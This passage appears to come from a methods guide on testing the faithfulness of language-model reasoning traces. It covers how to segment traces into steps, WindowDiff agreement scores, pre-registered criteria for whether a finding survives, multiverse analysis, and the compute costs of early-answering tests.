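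To make the random blocks, the researcher lists how many sentences each paragraph has, shuffles the list, and joins neighbouring sentences into blocks of those sizes. If the real paragraphs had 1, 3 and 2 sentences, the blocks might have 3, 2 and 1. Repeating the shuffle perhaps 20 times shows how much the score varies by chance.

This control is weak when paragraphs are short. The example trace has 181 sentence ends before the final one, and 111 of them are also paragraph breaks, so about 61% of the random cuts would fall at paragraph breaks. Larger blocks allow a sharper contrast. Joining the paragraphs in groups of four leaves 27 cuts, and the researcher can move each one to the nearest sentence end inside a paragraph. If the score changes, the paragraph breaks probably matter.

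Shifting the cuts between sentences by a few tokens tests whether it matters that a step ends with a complete thought. The cuts should move later in one run and earlier in another, because moving them only later would give the model more text before every forced answer, which could raise agreement for a reason unrelated to broken sentences. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with neighbouring cuts, but they moved the cuts by whole steps.

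Editing tests also need to control the amount of text that changes. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens and a paragraph has three sentences.

| Edit | Tokens changed |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 20 |
| One whole paragraph | 60 |
| Three sentences from different paragraphs, all at once | 60 |

Editing the paragraph may flip more answers than editing one sentence only because it changes three times as much text. If the third edit flips as many answers as the paragraph edit, the amount of text is probably the explanation. If it flips fewer, it matters that the edited sentences belong together, as in the cinema trace, where both copies of 391 were in the same paragraph. When the edits insert mistakes, the paragraph edit and the third edit should also contain the same number of false statements.

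### Measuring how much two segmentations agree

A study that compares several segmentation rules should report how much their cuts differ. The simplest measures are precision and recall. When rule A is compared with rule B, precision is the share of A's cuts that B also makes, and recall is the share of B's cuts that A also makes. Both measures penalize a cut that is one sentence off as much as one that is ten sentences off.

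Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, proposed WindowDiff to give partial credit for near misses. A window of fixed length slides along the text, and the measure counts how often the two segmentations have different numbers of cuts inside it:

WindowDiff = windows with different numbers of cuts / (*N* − *k*)

Here *N* is the number of sentences and *k* is the window length, commonly half the average segment length in the reference. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means disagreement in every window.

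Suppose a trace has 24 sentences in four paragraphs of six, so the reference cuts come after sentences 6, 12 and 18. A window length of 3 gives 21 windows.

| Other segmentation | Precision | Recall | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut moved to sentence 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2/21 = 0.10 |
| First cut moved to sentence 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6/21 = 0.29 |
| First cut missing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3/21 = 0.14 |
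| A cut after every sentence | 0.13 | 1.00 | 21/21 = 1.00 |

WindowDiff separates the first two rows, which precision and recall can't do. Its main weakness for studies of step size appears in the last row, where the sentence rule keeps every paragraph cut but gets the worst possible score because it adds 20 others. So WindowDiff is useful for comparing rules that make similar numbers of cuts, but recall is better for checking that two rules are nested.

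Sentences are also too large a unit for many reasoning traces. With 182 sentences in 112 paragraphs, half the average paragraph is 0.8 sentences, so the window is one sentence and near misses get no partial credit. Measuring in tokens avoids this because a 40-token paragraph gives a 20-token window.

No one seems to have used WindowDiff to compare segmentations of reasoning traces. The closest recent use is in *ClearFairy* (2025), a system for recording how people make creative decisions, which used it to evaluate how a language model divided their transcripts.

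A good average can also hide a minority of badly segmented traces. In Banfi and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 Mini, the steps matched well overall, but in about 13% of traces more than a tenth of the steps were wrong. If those traces come mostly from one model or one kind of question, they could still bias a comparison.

Two segmentations that agree closely can also give different scores, because moving one cut past the result of a calculation hardly changes WindowDiff but can change the forced answer.

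### Deciding in advance what counts as survival

Almost any second segmentation will change a score slightly, so before rescoring, the researcher should write down which changes would count against the finding, given what it claims.

| Claim | The finding survives if |
|---|---|
| Direction, such as "monotone traces are more often correct" | The 95% interval for the difference stays on the same side of zero under every rule |
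| Ranking of models or tasks | Every pair that was clearly separated under the original rule stays in the same order |
| Level, such as "60% of traces are faithful" | The whole 95% interval for the change lies within a stated margin, such as 5 points |

By these criteria, the two models in the *RFEval* pilot kept their order, but both scores changed by much more than 5 points. The wording of the last criterion matters because a change that is not statistically significant can still be large. If a small study estimates a change of −3 points with an interval from −20 to +14, the level could have fallen by 20 points.

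Cochran's reproduction shows how to fix such criteria beforehand. Its registered plan required the interval for the accuracy gap to lie above zero on both question sets, and it defined a correlation as negligible if its absolute value was below 0.10. Cochran calculated the intervals by resampling whole problems 1,000 times. A segmentation study should also resample whole problems and keep all segmented versions of a trace together, because steps from one trace are not independent and each trace can be compared with itself.

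The report should also contain enough detail for readers to apply a different criterion. It should give positions in tokens as well as steps, the pass rate per check next to any all-or-nothing score, and the share of traces each rule excludes next to that rule's score. If the rules exclude different traces, the researcher should also compare scores on the traces that all the rules keep. A study that caps the number of steps, as Cochran's did at eight, should report how many traces reach the cap.

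Even a rate per step should be reported alongside a rate in another unit, such as tokens. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues warn that rates per step depend on how finely the rule splits a trace. They used a panel of models to flag faulty steps in 1,920 traces that averaged 13,025 tokens, and the panel flagged 8,711 of 295,453 steps, or 2.9%. If neighbouring steps were merged in pairs and no two flagged steps fell in the same pair, the share would double to 5.9%, but there would still be 0.35 flagged steps per 1,000 tokens.

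### Running every defensible analysis

Segmentation is one of several choices that can change a result. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis to handle such choices in psychology. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, run the analysis with every combination, and report all the results. This shows how stable the finding is and which choices it depends on.

Steegen et al. reanalyzed a published study which found that fertility affected single women's religiosity differently from that of women in relationships, with a p value of 0.012. They listed alternatives for five decisions, such as which days counted as fertile and which participants to exclude. Where possible, they took the alternatives from the original researchers' earlier papers, so that the options would be ones those researchers considered reasonable. The first data set allowed 180 combinations, and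 120 remained after removing the self-contradictory ones. Only 7 of the 120 gave a significant result.

For early answering, a small multiverse analysis could combine four segmentation rules (sentences, paragraphs, discourse words and 40-token windows), two ways of treating steps under 100 characters (keep them or join them to the next step), and three scores (first match, last change and area over the curve). That makes 24 combinations. Joining short steps defeats the purpose of equal windows, so the three combinations that join steps in 40-token windows can be dropped, which leaves 21. Results for each score should be shown separately, since area and first match are in different units.

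A specification curve is a convenient way to display each set of estimates. It arranges them in order and shows the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). If all the lowest estimates came from splitting the reasoning by paragraph, a reader would see it immediately.

Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that analytic choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis. This is true of segmentation rules, since researchers have no agreed definition of a step. Still, not every rule is worth including. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the method to computational social science, describes criticism of a multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations, most of them inferior to the alternatives. Similarly, a tokenizer that cuts after "Fig." would make a finding look fragile because of a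 splitting error. *Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have results.

The share of combinations that support a finding is also not the probability that the finding is true. All 21 results would use the same traces, and adding three more sentence tokenizers could raise the share without adding much evidence.

A list of choices may also leave out some that affect the results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which maps the choices AI agents make when they analyse data, cites a study in which many research teams analysed the same question. The choices the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. Publishing the traces and code lets others test choices that the original researchers did not think to list.

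*ForkSCOPE* is about data analysis, and no full multiverse analysis of segmentation rules for a faithfulness test appears to exist yet. Li and colleagues did something similar for one setting, trying nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.5, for deciding that a model had internally committed to an answer. The average agreement score changed by less than 0.003, and the models' ranking stayed the same. They used the same steps throughout, so they didn't test the effect of step size, but the same kind of sweep would work for segmentation rules.

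### What the comparison costs for one trace

Because early answering starts from the empty trace, Scalena and colleagues count *n* + 1 forced answers for a trace with *n* steps. So 182 sentences need 183 forced answers and 112 paragraphs need 113.

If the rules are nested, the 183 answers for the sentence cuts already include the 113 for the paragraph cuts, so scoring the paragraphs requires no new answers. The random blocks require none either, because all their cuts fall at sentence ends. If the two rules shared only the empty and full traces, they would need 294 answers in total. Moving the sentence cuts by a few tokens adds 181 answers for each direction.

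Each forced answer also requires the model to read the trace up to that point. For *n* equal steps in a trace of *T* tokens, the total is:

Tokens read = *T*(*n* + 1)/2

For a 5,000-token trace, that is 457,500 tokens if the trace is split into 182 sentences and 282,500 if it is split into 112 paragraphs. Most of this is repetition, because every truncated trace begins with the same text. Software that stores the model's computation for that text can process the trace once, and each forced answer then adds only a short prompt and a few output tokens.

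Editing tests can't save as much computation. Editing every sentence and then every paragraph takes 294 edits, and the model has to reprocess the text after each one. If the model also rewrites that text at its original length, the sentence edits alone require it to generate about as much text as 91 complete traces.

The cost of having a judge label each step separately rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

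### Cheaper designs and what they miss

Testing fewer cut points saves computation. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a study of redundant reasoning, does this for traces with more than 30 steps. It forces answers at about 30 evenly spaced points and uses the earliest point where the answer is correct. Longer traces therefore get a coarser test, since the points are about two steps apart in a 60-step trace but would be about six apart in a 182-step trace.

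A researcher can recover some of the detail by testing more cuts around a change. For the 182-sentence trace, reading the answer after every thirteenth sentence takes 15 forced answers, including the one for the empty trace. If the answer first matches the final one at sentence 130, the researcher then tests the 12 cuts after sentences 118 through 129, for a total of 27 forced answers instead of 183. A binary search over the whole trace would need only about eight, besides the two at the ends.

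Both shortcuts work perfectly if the forced answer changes to the final answer once and stays there. Suppose instead that it matches the final answer after sentences 40 to 45, differs after sentences 46 to 119, and matches again from sentence 120 on, except after sentences 150 to 152.

| | All 183 forced answers | 27 forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Sentence 40 | Sentence 120 |
| Commitment after the last change | Sentence 153 | Sentence 120 |
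| Area over the curve | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The design that uses less compute gets the area nearly right but misplaces both commitment points. It also makes the model look more decisive than it is, because the two points now coincide.

These savings matter most for long traces, but in the study by Scalena and colleagues, long traces also tended to contain more temporary guesses. A design that makes these savings would miss many of those guesses.

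To measure how much a shortcut misses, the researcher can test every sentence in a random sample of traces. For 500 traces of this length, testing 50 completely and the other 450 with 27 forced answers each would take 21,300 forced answers, instead of the 91,500 needed to test every trace completely. The sample should include long traces in proportion to their number, since a sample of short ones would probably make the shortcut look more accurate than it is.
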